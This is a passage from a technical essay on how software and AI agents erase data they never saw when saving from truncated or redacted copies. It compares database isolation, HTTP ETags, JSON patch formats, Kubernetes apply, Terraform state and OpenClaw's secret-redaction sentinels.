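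The method has a weakness that matters more now than in 1994. The softbot treated the output of `ls -a` as a complete list of files because a programmer had described the command that way. If a harness cuts the listing to 50 lines, that description is wrong, and the agent records the listing as complete when it isn't. The record therefore has to come from the software that cut the listing, or at least take the cut into account. The researchers also assumed that nobody else was changing the files, although the softbot attached expiry times to its beliefs.

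For the settings file, a record like this would mark the port as complete, the password as unknown and the address list as incomplete. A harness could then allow a full replacement only if everything in the file was marked complete, and allow a change to just the port if the port was marked complete.

### When is another read worth its cost?

An agent can't investigate forever. Weld and Etzioni warn that one with incomplete information might neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers. Golden and colleagues mention decision theory as an elegant way to work out the value of more information, but left it aside in favor of something they could fully implement. For a single write, the calculation is short. Another read is worth its cost if

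*r* < *p* × *d* × *L*

where *r* is the cost of the read, *p* is the probability that the write would destroy something hidden, *d* is the probability that the read would reveal this in time to prevent it, and *L* is the cost of the loss.

Suppose losing the addresses would cost $500, reading the rest of the file costs 2 cents, and doing so would certainly reveal the problem. Reading is then worthwhile if *p* is above 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000. Asking the user might take $5 of their time, which is worthwhile only if *p* is above 1%. By this rule, an agent should read more before almost any full replacement but ask questions much less often.

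The value of *d* depends on the tool. If a tool always stops at 50 addresses, reading the file again with it has a *d* of 0, so the second read is useless however large the risk is.

The rule's main weakness is that the agent has to estimate *p*, the chance that something is missing, from a view that may give no sign of it. Suppose 5% of views omit something the write would destroy, but the agent puts the chance at 1 in 100,000. It expects a read to save half a cent, so it never spends the 2 cents to do one. Over 1,000 edits, it destroys hidden content about 50 times at a cost of $25,000, while reading every time would have cost $20.

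An agent that instead greatly overestimates *p* wastes at most 2 cents per edit. When a read costs so much less than the possible loss, requiring a read before every full replacement makes more sense than relying on the agent's estimate. The estimate matters more if reading is expensive or if a recent backup makes the loss small.

Experience with one harness may not carry over to another. The harness that Sehgal and colleagues studied shortened 34% of its tool results, while only 0.92% of tool results in *TurnCost* contained truncation markers. Used as rough values of *p*, these rates give expected losses of $170 and $4.60 per edit. Either loss justifies a 2-cent read, but only the first justifies a $5 question. A model can't easily tell which kind of harness it is running in, but the developers can if they log every cut, so they are better placed to set *p*.

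## How do databases and web APIs stop a writer from erasing what it did not see?

Databases and web APIs can refuse a write if the data has changed since the writer read it, or let the writer send only the change instead of a whole new copy. Refusing outdated writes doesn't protect unseen data when an agent's copy is current but truncated. Sending only the change usually does, but several common formats replace a list as one unit, so writing back a truncated list can still erase the missing items.

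### Two writers and one number

A lost update happens when two writers read the same value, both change it, and the later save overwrites the earlier one. Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, illustrate this with a single number. Suppose the number is a product's stock, and two clerks are recording deliveries of 30 and 20 items:

| Time | Clerk A | Clerk B | Stored stock |
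| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reads 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | | Reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | | Adds 20 and saves 120 | 120 |
| 4 | Adds 30 and saves 130 | | 130 |

The stock should be 150. Clerk B's 20 items are missing, although B's save succeeded and nobody miscalculated. Clerk A's copy was complete, but it was out of date by the time A saved.

### Atomic updates and row locks

The simplest remedy is to send the database the change instead of the result. In SQL, the standard language for databases, clerk A could run:

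```
UPDATE products SET stock = stock + 30 WHERE id = 7;
```

In an atomic update, the database reads the current stock and writes the new one in a single step that no other write can interrupt. If both clerks use atomic updates, the stock ends at 150 whoever goes first. An atomic update also works from a partial view, because the clerk doesn't need to know the current stock. But it only works for changes the database can compute, such as adding 30 to a number, and not for changes like rewriting a paragraph in a friendlier tone.

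A program can also lock a row (the record for one product) when reading it. Many SQL databases offer this through `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE`. If both clerks use it, B's read waits until A has saved 130, and B then saves 150.

Locks work better for programs that finish in milliseconds than for agents. If an agent locks a row and then takes two minutes to decide what to write, everyone else who wants to change that row has to wait. And if the agent runs each SQL command through a separate shell call, the database releases the lock right after the read, when the connection closes.

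### Isolation levels

Databases group reads and writes into transactions, which either take effect completely or not at all. The isolation level is a setting that controls how far transactions running at the same time can affect each other. Berenson and colleagues showed that the SQL standard's definitions of these levels were ambiguous and left out several problems, including the lost update. They compared the levels on each problem:

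| Isolation level | Can an update be lost? |
| --- | --- |
| Read uncommitted | Yes |
| Read committed | Yes |
| Cursor stability | Sometimes |
| Repeatable read | No |
| Snapshot isolation | No |
| Serializable | No |

A database that implements repeatable read with locks prevents the loss by locking everything a transaction has read until the transaction ends. In the stock example, A and B each hold a lock that stops the other from saving, so the database has to cancel one of the two transactions.

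Under snapshot isolation, each transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction started. It can save only if no other transaction has saved a change to the same data since then, a rule called first-committer-wins. B saves 120 first, so the database cancels A's transaction, and A has to start again from 120.

Snapshot isolation can miss conflicts because it compares only what transactions write, not what they read. In an example from Berenson and colleagues, a rule limits a set of tasks to a total of 8 hours. Two transactions each find 7 hours of tasks and add a 1-hour task. Both succeed because they create different rows, and the total becomes 9 hours. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) likewise finds that snapshot isolation prevents lost updates but can still allow transactions to break a rule that links two values.

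Many programs lack even this protection. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, uses read committed by default, so the clerks' program would lose B's delivery under that setting.

### Optimistic concurrency control

Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed methods that don't use locks. They called them optimistic because they rely on "hoping" that transactions won't conflict, and undo the work if they do. UNSW's *Optimistic Concurrency Control (cont)*, from a university course on databases, divides such a transaction into three phases:

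1. Read the data and change a local copy.
2. Check for conflicts with other updates.
3. Write the local copy to the database if there are none.

Many applications do this with a version number in each row. An agent that read version 7 of a settings record would save it like this:

```
UPDATE settings SET body = '...', version = 8
WHERE id = 3 AND version = 7;
```

If someone else has saved version 8 in the meantime, no row matches and the database changes nothing. It returns a count of 0 changed rows, which means the program has to read the record again and redo the edit.

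Rejecting a save if the record has changed suits agents better than locking the record, because other writers don't have to wait while the agent works. But Berenson and colleagues warn that a long transaction competing with many short ones will probably fail. An agent that needs two minutes to edit a record that changes every ten seconds would almost never be able to save its edit. An atomic update avoids this problem.

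### The same check over HTTP

On the web, the version number is called an ETag, a label that the server attaches to a particular version of what it sends. The client returns the label in a header called If-Match, which asks the server to carry out the write only if the label still matches. In this example, an agent and a colleague have both read version "v7" of a settings file:

| Step | Request | Server's response |
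| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Agent: `GET /settings` | 200 OK, `ETag: "v7"`, and the file |
| 2 | Colleague: `PUT /settings` with `If-Match: "v7"` | 204 No Content, `ETag: "v8"` |
| 3 | Agent: `PUT /settings` with `If-Match: "v7"` | 412 Precondition Failed |
| 4 | Agent: `PUT /settings` without If-Match | 428 Precondition Required |
| 5 | Agent: `GET /settings` | 200 OK, `ETag: "v8"`, and the new file |
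| 6 | Agent: `PUT /settings` with `If-Match: "v8"` | 204 No Content, `ETag: "v9"` |

The server refuses the write in step 3 with a 412 error because the colleague has already replaced v7. Under the IETF's *RFC 9110*, the current HTTP standard, the server may skip the error if it can tell that the requested change has already gone through. This helps a client that is retrying because it never received the reply to its first attempt.

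In step 4, the agent sends a write without the check, and the server responds that the check is required. Nottingham and Fielding (2012) introduced the 428 response for this purpose in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*, but they made it optional and warn that clients can't rely on it. GIG Cymru's *concurrency control*, a rule for programmers in the Welsh health service, requires servers to use both the 412 and 428 responses. But under the API guidelines of Infusionsoft, a maker of sales software, servers normally accept a write without If-Match and let the last write win.

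A server might also ignore the If-Match header. On the HTTP working group's mailing list, Strauss quotes a 2025 message in which Mike Kistler cited the rule that new headers should be safe to ignore and asked whether If-Match is. It isn't safe to ignore when used to prevent lost updates, because the client relies on the server to check. A developer can test a server by sending a write with a made-up ETag in If-Match to a throwaway record. If the server makes the change instead of returning 412, it is ignoring the header.

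An agent could also defeat the check by retrying carelessly. A 412 response may include the current ETag, so the agent could paste "v8" into its old request and resend the same outdated file. *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026) would forbid this and normally require the client to fetch the new version and work out its edit again. This is one person's proposal for an internet standard, but the advice applies to any system with version checks.

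### A fresh copy can still be partial

All these checks test whether the copy is up to date. None tests whether it is complete, and the two can vary independently:

| | Complete copy | Partial copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Fresh** | The server accepts the write, and nothing is lost | The server accepts the write, and the missing content is lost |
| **Stale** | The server rejects the write | The server rejects the write, but accepts it after a fresh, partial read |

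The settings file from the worked example belongs in the top right cell. The server sends all 202 values with the ETag "v7", and the agent's tools then mask the password and cut the list to 50 addresses. The agent changes the port and sends its copy back with `If-Match: "v7"`. Nobody else has changed the file, so the ETag still matches, and the server accepts the write and deletes 150 addresses.

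The response may even look reassuring, because it can include a new ETag. The HTTP standard allows a server to send one after a PUT only if it stored exactly what the client sent, and here the server stored the eight asterisks and 50 addresses exactly as it received them.

The bottom right cell is nearly as bad. The agent receives a 412 error and correctly reads the file again, but the same tool cuts the list off at the same place. The second write then succeeds and erases the entries the agent never saw.

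The ETag check doesn't detect the missing text because the ETag identifies the file as the server sent it, before the harness shortened it. The agent returns that ETag unchanged instead of computing one from the text it received.

HTTP marks one kind of partial copy. If a client asks for a range of bytes, the server answers with status code 206 instead of 200, so that software storing the response doesn't mistake it for the whole. But the first page of a long list usually arrives with a 200, and so does a record with a masked field. The code also stays 200 if a harness truncates the response.

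Jurkovikj's proposal addresses part of this problem. It distinguishes the complete state of a resource from "projected" views, which may omit or summarize some of it. In the basic mode, a client can write only to the resource that exposes the complete state, and it must supply the ETag for that complete version. An agent that has read an article only as Markdown therefore can't use the Markdown page's ETag to replace the full record.

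The proposal's other mode is riskier for an agent. It uses a second kind of label, which Jurkovikj's *Semantic Validators for HTTP* defines for the underlying state, so every view of the article has the same label. That label shows that a Markdown view is up to date, but not that it is complete. Writing through the view is therefore safe only if the server limits the change to what the view includes. In either mode, the server can't detect whether a harness removed part of the complete version after receiving it.

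### PUT, PATCH and fragments

A PUT request replaces a whole resource, while a PATCH request describes a change to it. A PUT request can also be marked as containing only part of the resource. An older rule prohibited this, but some servers accepted such requests anyway, and Thomson asked the working group whether it would "correct reality or the spec". The current standard acknowledges that some servers support them.

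According to Wright (2026), in *Byte Range PATCH*, a server that doesn't support partial PUT requests would normally ignore the Content-Range header and replace the entire resource with the fragment. Wright's draft, which the IETF's working group on HTTP APIs has adopted, sends fragments by PATCH instead. A server that doesn't support the patch format can then return an error, leaving the file unchanged.

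In Wright's example, the client writes "wxyz" at an offset of 2 in a file containing the digits 0 to 9, which gives 01wxyz6789. An agent could change the port from 8080 to 9090 this way, because both are four characters long. It couldn't change 8080 to 10080, because the operation doesn't make room for extra text and the fifth digit would overwrite the character after the port.

### JSON Merge Patch

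Formats that name fields are more practical. Suppose the server stores the settings as JSON, with three fields called `port`, `password` and `allowed`, where `allowed` is the list of 200 addresses. Hoffman and Snell (2014), in *JSON Merge Patch*, define a format in which the client sends a small document shaped like the original. To change the port, it sends:

```
{ "port": 9090 }
```

The server applies four rules:

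- If a field is in the patch, its value replaces the stored one.
- If a field isn't in the patch, the server leaves it alone.
- If a field's value in the patch is null (JSON's word for "no value"), the server deletes the field.
- If a field holds a nested group of fields, the server applies these rules inside the group. A list is not a group, so the server replaces it whole.

The port edit is safe, and the password and all 200 addresses survive. But suppose that the tool that hides the password shows it as null instead of asterisks, and the agent includes every field it received:

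```
{ "port": 9090, "password": null }
```

The server now deletes the password. Under these rules, an unknown value and a request to delete look the same if both are written as null.

The rule for lists causes the loss that partial updates are supposed to prevent. An agent that adds one address has to replace the whole list, which deletes the 150 addresses it never received, as in the worked example.

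The format can do even more damage if the agent has misunderstood the structure. Suppose a converter displays the addresses as numbered fields, and the agent sends a patch that changes only number 3:

```
{ "allowed": { "3": "203.0.113.9" } }
```

The patch contains a group of fields where the server holds a list. In Hoffman and Snell's pseudocode, the server then discards the list and starts from an empty group, so all 200 addresses disappear and the field holds a single entry. A server that validates its settings might reject this result, but the format permits it.

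### JSON Patch and its test operation

Bryan and Nottingham (2013), in *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Patch*, take another approach, in which the client sends a list of operations. Each operation gives the path to the value it affects. The agent could change the port like this:

```
[
  { "op": "test",    "path": "/port", "value": 8080 },
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/port", "value": 9090 }
]
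```

The test operation compares the stored value with the one the client supplies. If any operation fails, the server makes none of the changes, even those listed before the failure.

This format can change a list without sending all of it. A hyphen at the end of a path stands for the end of the list, so the agent can add an address it has chosen while knowing nothing about the rest:

```
[ { "op": "add", "path": "/allowed/-", "value": "203.0.113.9" } ]
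```

Removing an address is less convenient because the path identifies it by its position in the list. If somebody has inserted an entry since the agent read the list, position 12, for example, may now hold a different address. The agent can avoid removing the wrong one by first testing that position 12 holds the address it means to remove.

The test operation can also detect a truncated copy, which an ETag can't. Two lists count as equal only if they have the same length and the same values in the same order. If the agent has to replace the whole list, it can first test the stored list against the 50 addresses it has. The server holds 200, so the test fails and the write doesn't happen. Testing the password against eight asterisks would also fail. Software could generate these tests automatically from the text the model received.

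A JSON Patch test checks only the path it names, and clients don't have to include one. Testing a long list also means sending it twice. A client can still replace the entire document by giving an empty path.

JSON Patch also helps when a view contains placeholders, because its copy and move operations transfer a value from one path to another without the client handling it. An agent could move the real password into a new `database` section without having seen it.

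### Google's field masks

Many of Google's APIs take the new values separately from a list of fields to change, called a field mask. An agent could send its entire lossy copy, asterisks included, with a mask that contains only `port`, and the server would change the port and ignore the rest. This makes extra fields harmless, unlike in JSON Merge Patch, where including a field is enough to change it.

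This protection works only if the update includes a mask. According to Google's documentation for the field mask type, an update without a mask applies to all fields and could reset ones the client doesn't know about. Under Google's later API design rules, services should treat a missing mask as covering only the fields that have a value. In the settings example, the update would still write the asterisks and the 50 addresses. A mask can also delete data, because the update clears any field that is listed in the mask but blank in the copy.

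Lists are also a weak point, because a mask can't name a single entry. Google's design rules note that a client has to read the list, change it and send the whole list back, and they offer separate methods for adding and removing entries as an alternative. The documentation for the mask type calls for appending new entries to the stored list, but some Google services replace the stored list instead.

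The table compares the methods for the agent whose copy of the file has a masked password and only 50 of the 200 addresses. Nobody else is editing the file. The agent submits its edited copy when using PUT or the field masks, and sends only the field or entry that changes when using the patches.

| Method | Changing the port | Adding one address |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PUT | 151 values lost | 151 values lost |
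| PUT with a correct ETag | 151 values lost | 151 values lost |
| JSON Merge Patch | No loss | 150 values lost |
| JSON Patch | No loss | No loss |
| Field mask, service replaces lists | No loss | 150 values lost |
| Field mask, service appends to lists | No loss | No loss, but 50 duplicates |

### Programs that load only some fields

Ordinary application code has to handle partial copies as well, because loading every column of a large table is slow. Django, a web framework for the Python language, lets a program defer fields, meaning that it loads them only when the program uses them:

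```
s = Settings.objects.defer("password", "allowed").get(id=3)
s.port = 9090
s.save()
```

According to Django's documentation, saving such a record writes only the fields that the program loaded, so the password and the address list stay as they were. Django can do this because it tracks which fields it has loaded, much as the softbot of the 1990s recorded which of its facts were complete.

Django tracks only whole fields, though. If a program loads the address list, shows an agent the first 50 entries and assigns the agent's edited version back to the record, Django saves the shorter list. It also saves asterisks if the program assigns them to the deferred password field.

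Some other tools have no such record. Entity Framework Core, Microsoft's database library for .NET, has an Update method that usually marks every field of an object as changed. If a web form supplies only the port, the program may build a settings object with every other field blank and pass it to Update. The library then overwrites the stored values with blanks wherever the database permits them. Microsoft's tutorial for its web framework warns that a common coding pattern clears existing data this way, and recommends reading the stored data first and changing only the fields on the form. Hibernate, a Java library, can cause the same loss when a program passes a half-filled object to its merge method.

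In MongoDB, a database that stores JSON-like documents, the `updateOne` command can set a single field, while `replaceOne` replaces the whole document. If a program fetches only the port field and passes the result to `replaceOne`, it deletes every other field except the document's ID.

### Fields that a program has no definition for

Protocol Buffers, Google's compact format for exchanging data between programs, lets older software preserve fields it doesn't recognize. Each field has a number, and each program has definitions for the fields it can interpret. Suppose a newer version of the settings service adds a timeout as field 4. An older program that reads the settings has no definition for field 4, but it keeps the raw bytes and includes them when it saves, so it can change the port without erasing the timeout.

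Google removed this feature in the first releases of the format's third version and later restored it, so a program built on one of those early releases may still drop unknown fields. Even with current releases, a program loses unknown fields if it converts a message to JSON or copies the known fields one by one into a new message.

Language models work with text, so an agent's tool will typically convert the settings to JSON before showing them to the model, and this conversion drops the timeout. If the tool then builds a new message from the model's JSON and saves it over the old one, the stored settings lose the timeout too. The tool can avoid this by keeping the original message and copying only the new port into it.

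### What an agent loses when it writes a whole file

Most of these protections are in a server or a library, and an agent with a shell can bypass both. If it saves the settings by writing out a complete new file, it loses nearly all of them:

| Protection | What happens with a whole-file write |
| --- | --- |
| ETag or version number | The file system stores the new text without comparing versions |
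| Row locks and isolation levels | An ordinary file has no rows or transactions |
| Patches and field masks | No server picks out the intended change |
| Deferred fields | Nothing records which parts the agent received |
| Unknown fields | They survive only if the agent's text includes them |

An agent in a shell can still make a partial update by using a program that reads the full file itself. For example, jq, a command-line tool for editing JSON, can change the port without the agent reading any of the addresses:

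```
jq '.port = 9090' settings.json > new.json && mv new.json settings.json
```

The temporary file is necessary. If the agent redirected the output straight to `settings.json`, the shell would empty that file before jq could read it, much as Antigravity's script emptied its source files.

SQL commands run from a shell keep the database's own protections, including atomic updates, but bypass any rules in the application. Suppose the agent changes the port directly in the database without raising the version number. A colleague who read the record earlier still has a matching version number, so the application accepts the colleague's save, which restores the old port. Jurkovikj's proposal therefore requires every route that can change the data, including administrators' tools and scheduled jobs, to take part in the version check.

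## How do configuration tools handle values that the editor cannot see?

Configuration tools often have to save edits from someone who has seen only part of the configuration. Some record what each editor submitted earlier, so they can tell whether the editor removed a missing setting or another program added it. Others replace each secret with a placeholder and restore the real value when the edited copy comes back. Both methods prevent common losses, but saving a truncated copy can still delete whatever is missing from it.

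### Kubernetes apply: merging three versions

Kubernetes is software that runs applications across many machines. Users describe the configuration they want in a file called a manifest and submit it with the command `kubectl apply`. The stored version usually contains more than the manifest, because Kubernetes fills in defaults and other programs write to the same object. For example, an autoscaler changes the number of running copies of an application as traffic rises and falls. Replacing the stored version with the manifest would erase these additions.

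To avoid this, kubectl compares three versions: the manifest that the user last applied, the live object, and the new manifest. It keeps the last applied version in a note attached to the object. In a simplified example, a user changes the port and removes a debugging option:

| Field | Last applied | Live | New manifest | After apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `port` | 8080 | 8080 | 9090 | 9090 |
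| `debug` | true | true | absent | deleted |
| `replicas` | absent | 5 | absent | 5 |

The new manifest lacks both `debug` and `replicas`. kubectl deletes `debug` because the user's previous manifest included it, and keeps `replicas` because that number came from somewhere else. Comparing only the live object and the new manifest wouldn't distinguish the two fields.

The same rule is dangerous for an agent with a truncated manifest. Suppose a manifest defines 200 separate settings, and the agent receives only the first 50, changes one and applies the result. The other 150 are in the last applied version but not in the new one, so kubectl deletes them. The merge protects settings that other writers added, but not settings in the user's own file that the agent didn't receive. The 150 settings would survive if the note with the last applied version were missing, because kubectl would then have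 no record that the user had submitted them.

The merge also depends on how the data is divided. Kubernetes merges some lists entry by entry and replaces others whole. Many teams store an entire settings file as one piece of text inside a Kubernetes object, which Kubernetes treats as a single value. If the settings file from the worked example were stored this way, changing the port using the lossy view would destroy the same 151 values.

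Kubernetes can catch some placeholders by accident. It normally holds passwords in base64, an encoding that uses only letters, digits and a few symbols. The server refuses `********` and `[REDACTED]` as passwords because base64 doesn't include asterisks or brackets. But it would store `REDACTED`, which is valid base64.

### Server-side apply: recording who owns each field

Kubernetes later added a version of apply that does the merging on the server and records which program, or "manager", set each field. When a manager applies a manifest, the server follows these rules:

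- If the manifest changes a field that another manager owns, the server reports a conflict and rejects the request, unless the manager forces it.
- If the manifest omits a field that the manager applied before, the server deletes the field, but only if no other manager owns it.
- If the manifest omits a field that the manager never applied, the server leaves the field alone.

This protects hidden values well if the agent has its own manager name and sends only the port. The agent has to force the change because the port belongs to the user. The password and addresses aren't in the request, so they stay as they were.

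Forcing the request is riskier if the agent sends its whole copy, in which eight asterisks replace the password. The server reports conflicts on both the port and the password, because the asterisks differ from the stored password. If the agent then forces the request, it overwrites both fields, since the force option applies to every conflict at once. The error lists the conflicting fields, so a careful agent could remove the password from the request and try again.

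The protection also depends on the manager name. kubectl uses the same default name for everyone who runs a server-side apply, so an agent and its user may look like one manager. If the agent then leaves out settings that the user applied, the server treats the omission as a deletion.

### Terraform: what a missing entry means

Terraform, the program involved in the DataTalks.Club deletion, compares a written configuration with a state file that lists the resources it manages. A normal run has these steps:

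1. Terraform locks the state, if the storage supports locking, so that two runs can't change it at the same time.
2. It refreshes the state by asking the cloud provider for the current settings of every resource listed there.
3. It compares the result with the configuration and prints a plan of what it will create, change and destroy.
4. If the user approves, it carries out the plan, saves the new state and releases the lock.

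The refresh corrects outdated settings, but it covers only the resources in the state file. If the file is missing, as it was for DataTalks.Club, Terraform plans to create everything in the configuration again. When that plan is applied, some requests fail because a name is already in use, and others create duplicates. The fix is to recover the state file or import the existing resources into a new one.

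Terraform numbers successive versions of the state and gives each state file an identity. Its command for uploading a state rejects an older version or one with a different identity unless the user forces the upload. This check wouldn't have helped DataTalks.Club, where unpacking an archive replaced the state file directly on disk.

If a resource is in the state but not in the configuration, Terraform plans to destroy it, which is the opposite of what it does when the gap is in the state. So if an agent saves a truncated configuration file, the next run's plan will list every resource described after the cut for destruction. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` option doesn't help, because it is set in the resource's own description and disappears with the text that the agent dropped. Someone therefore has to read the plan to catch the deletions.

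### Sensitive and write-only values

Terraform hides secrets in two ways. It prints a sensitive value as "(sensitive value)" in its plans but stores the real value in the state file as plain text. It sends a write-only value to the cloud provider and never stores it. Terraform therefore can't compare a write-only value with an earlier one, so the user increases an accompanying version number to make Terraform send a new value.

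Suppose an agent has replaced a database password in the configuration with asterisks:

| | Sensitive | Write-only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored in the state | Yes | No |
| How Terraform detects a change | Compares the value with the state | Checks the version number |
| When the asterisks reach the database | On the next approved run | When someone raises the version number |
| What a reviewer can see | The password will change, but not to what | Nothing until the version number changes |

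Write-only values are better at keeping secrets out of files that an agent might read. But if an agent replaces a password with a mask, they can delay the damage by months, until somebody changes the password version for an unrelated reason. A configuration that only refers to a password stored elsewhere avoids both problems, because the agent has nothing to mask.

### Masked passwords in web forms

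Administration pages had this problem long before agents. A page for editing a database connection has to show that a password exists without revealing it. If the page fills the password box with asterisks and the server saves the form as submitted, a user who changes only the port also overwrites the password with asterisks.

Grafana, a program for monitoring dashboards, avoids placeholders for its data sources. When a client requests the settings, the server reports only which secrets exist:

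```
"secureJsonFields": { "password": true }
```

To change a secret, the client puts the new value in a separate group called `secureJsonData`. The server keeps any stored secret that is missing from this group and removes one only when the client sends an explicit empty value for it. An agent that sends back everything it received leaves the password unchanged, because it returns the value `true` in a different group, which the server doesn't treat as secrets.

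Grafana shows the secrets of the contact points that receive its alerts as `[REDACTED]`. This text is a sentinel, a placeholder that the server recognises when saving and replaces with the stored value. Superset, a tool for charts and data analysis, does the same with ten X's. According to a comment in its code, the check keeps the mask from overwriting the password. A minor drawback is that nobody can choose ten X's as a password.

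Checks that preserve hidden values are easy to get wrong. In early releases of version 3 of Apache Airflow, which runs scheduled data jobs, a connection could lose its password and other sensitive settings when a user edited it. The developers fixed this by comparing the edited form with the stored connection and restoring any sensitive field that still held the mask shown in place of its value.

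Masking a value too early can also hide it from the server's own programs. WordPress, the web publishing system, originally masked stored API keys whenever a program read the setting. Its developers moved the masking to the interface that sends data to outside clients, so that code on the server can read the real key normally.

### How OpenClaw hides and restores secrets

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps its configuration in one file, which can hold passwords, keys for AI models and tokens for services such as Slack and Discord. Until early 2026, the `config.get` command returned all of these in plain text to any program connected to OpenClaw's gateway, the background process that manages the agent.

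The code change OpenClaw's *security: redact credentials from config.get gateway responses* added both halves of a sentinel system. On reading, it looks for field names that contain "token", "password", "secret" or "api key" (with or without a character between the two words). It replaces each value with `__OPENCLAW_REDACTED__`:

```
Stored:    { port: 18789, auth: { token: "real-secret" } }
Returned:  { port: 18789, auth: { token: "__OPENCLAW_REDACTED__" } }
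```

On writing, the code goes through the submitted configuration field by field:

1. If the field's name looks secret and its value is exactly the sentinel, the code copies in the value from the stored file.
2. If the stored file has no such field, the code rejects the whole write and asks for an explicit value.
3. In every other case, it keeps the submitted value.

A user can change a password by typing a new one, or keep the old one by leaving the sentinel in place. The save has access to both the edited copy and the stored original, as the lens laws require when the view is lossy. The developers' tests include a version of the no-edit check, which redacts a sample configuration, restores it and confirms that the result equals the original.

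Step 2 matters when an agent copies an existing account to create a new one. The new account has a sentinel but no stored token, so OpenClaw rejects the write instead of saving the sentinel as the token. The error names the field. Later versions give the field's full path, such as `channels.newChannel.token`, so the agent can tell which account needs a value and ask the user for it.

The placeholder for a hidden value works only if the program writing the settings recognises it. OpenClaw's *security(cli): redact sensitive values in config get output* extended the redaction to the terminal command `config get`. An agent that runs this command and pastes the result into another program's settings will store OpenClaw's placeholder there as a password.

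### Why hiding maxTokens blocked saving

The first version hid too much. OpenClaw's `maxTokens` setting is a number, such as 65,536, that limits how much text a model can produce. Because the name contains "token", `config.get` replaced the number with the sentinel.

One of the commands for saving, `config.set`, validated the configuration before restoring the hidden values. Text was still in place of the hidden number, so validation failed and the command rejected the save, even if the user had only changed something unrelated. Another command, `config.patch`, restored the hidden values before validating, so the same edit could succeed.

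OpenClaw's *fix(config): avoid redacting maxTokens-like fields* narrowed the filter to match "token" only at the end of a name. Applied to the Codex settings discussed earlier, the new filter would correctly hide `experimental_bearer_token` and leave `model_auto_compact_token_limit` visible. But it would miss a field called `tokens` that held a list of credentials. By March, OpenClaw had added hints that mark individual fields as sensitive or not, so redaction no longer depended on names alone.

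This failure did little harm because OpenClaw refused the save. If OpenClaw had accepted text in place of a number and had also failed to restore the field's original value, it would have saved a meaningless string as the model's limit.

### List items that receive the wrong secret

The early code matches list items by position. The first item in the submitted list takes its secret from the first item in the stored list, the second from the second, and so on. This goes wrong when somebody deletes an item. Suppose a list holds three chat accounts, and an agent deletes the first:

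| Position | Stored before | Submitted | Stored after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Support, token A | Sales, sentinel | Sales, token A |
| 2 | Sales, token B | Hiring, sentinel | Hiring, token B |
| 3 | Hiring, token C | | |

The sales account now logs in with the support account's token, and token C is gone. The agent made the requested change correctly, and the stored configuration is valid and contains no leftover sentinel that would reveal the mistake. Reading the file again shows the same two accounts and two sentinels that the agent submitted.

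Both lens laws hold here, but the change-and-undo test fails. If the agent puts the support account back at the top with its sentinel, the third item has no stored counterpart, so OpenClaw rejects the write.

The damage is limited to secrets inside lists. In the sample configurations in OpenClaw's tests, most chat accounts are stored under names such as `workspace1`. The code finds those accounts by name, so deleting one doesn't affect the others.

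Current versions partly fix this problem. According to OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)*, the documentation for programs that edit the configuration, `config.patch` now matches list items by their `id` field if they have one. It also rejects a patch that removes list items unless the writer confirms the removal by naming the list. But naming the list turns off matching by `id`, and the documentation doesn't explain which secret each remaining item then receives. Nor does it explain how secrets are matched to list items in `config.apply`, which replaces the whole configuration. In March, OpenClaw's list tests covered only items that kept their positions, so they wouldn't have caught a swapped secret.

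### Sentinels outside the secret fields

`config.get` also returns the text of the file, with its comments and layout, for users who prefer to edit it directly. In this text, OpenClaw redacts secrets by value as well as by name. It replaces the longest secrets first so that replacing a short one doesn't break up a longer one that contains it.

The restoring step, however, checks only fields with secret-looking names. Suppose the gateway's password is "local", and an ordinary field, `label`, also has the value "local". The user then sees:

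```
{ password: "__OPENCLAW_REDACTED__", label: "__OPENCLAW_REDACTED__" }
```

When the user saves this text, the early code restores the password but keeps the sentinel as the new label. The sentinel might fail the validity check in a restricted field, but it would pass in one that accepts any text.

A secret can also be part of a longer value, such as a web address that contains an access key. Text redaction replaces only the key, leaving the sentinel in the middle of the address. The restoring step works only when the entire value is the sentinel, so it wouldn't repair this address even if the field's name suggested a secret.

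OpenClaw still had this problem in version 2026.3.22, where its own tests expected some leftover sentinels to stay in the saved configuration. Newer code treats the sentinel as reserved text and rejects any write that still contains one after the restoring step. This prevents the corruption, but the user has to supply the missing value before saving.

OpenClaw already tested whether the redacted text of a user's configuration file could be restored correctly. If it couldn't, the program generated new text from the running configuration, but this dropped the user's comments, added default settings and then failed the validity check. A proposed fix, *fix(config): prevent synthetic raw content in redaction fallback*, would make OpenClaw return no text in such cases, so the user would have to edit through a form. Testing every real file is better than relying on a sample file, because the fault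 depends on whether a particular password happens to match some other text.

### Guards against a truncated configuration

Restoring secrets doesn't bring back list entries that an agent never saw. OpenClaw has several other checks that can help, including one that directly addresses truncated views.

A program that uses `config.apply` or `config.patch` on an existing file must supply a base hash, a code that identifies the version it read. OpenClaw rejects the write if the file has changed since. The hash still identifies the real file when values are redacted, so even a change to a hidden password triggers the rejection. Like an ETag, the hash doesn't show whether the writer's copy was complete.

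OpenClaw's `config.patch` uses JSON Merge Patch, which replaces whole lists, so an agent that added one address to the settings file from its truncated view would delete the 150 addresses missing from that view. OpenClaw now rejects patches that remove list items unless the agent names the exact list in the `replacePaths` field. The documentation says this is meant to stop truncated `config.get` results from "silently clobbering" lists. The May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes no such rule for patches, though one terminal command already would not remove entries from a list of models without a `--replace` option.

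An agent could get around this rule by adding the list's name and trying again. But before any entries are lost, the agent learns from the rejection that its list is shorter than the stored one, which the truncated view may not have shown.

OpenClaw's *Configuration* also describes a size check. Unless a write explicitly allows destructive changes, the gateway blocks any of its own writes that would shrink the file by more than half and tries to save the rejected version for inspection. This is a useful last resort against large losses, but a list can lose many entries without triggering it. In the settings-file example, where the addresses make up most of the file, cutting them from 200 to 50 would trigger the check, but cutting them to 150 would not. The check also wouldn't have caught Cursor's 8 MiB fault, which removed about a third of the file.

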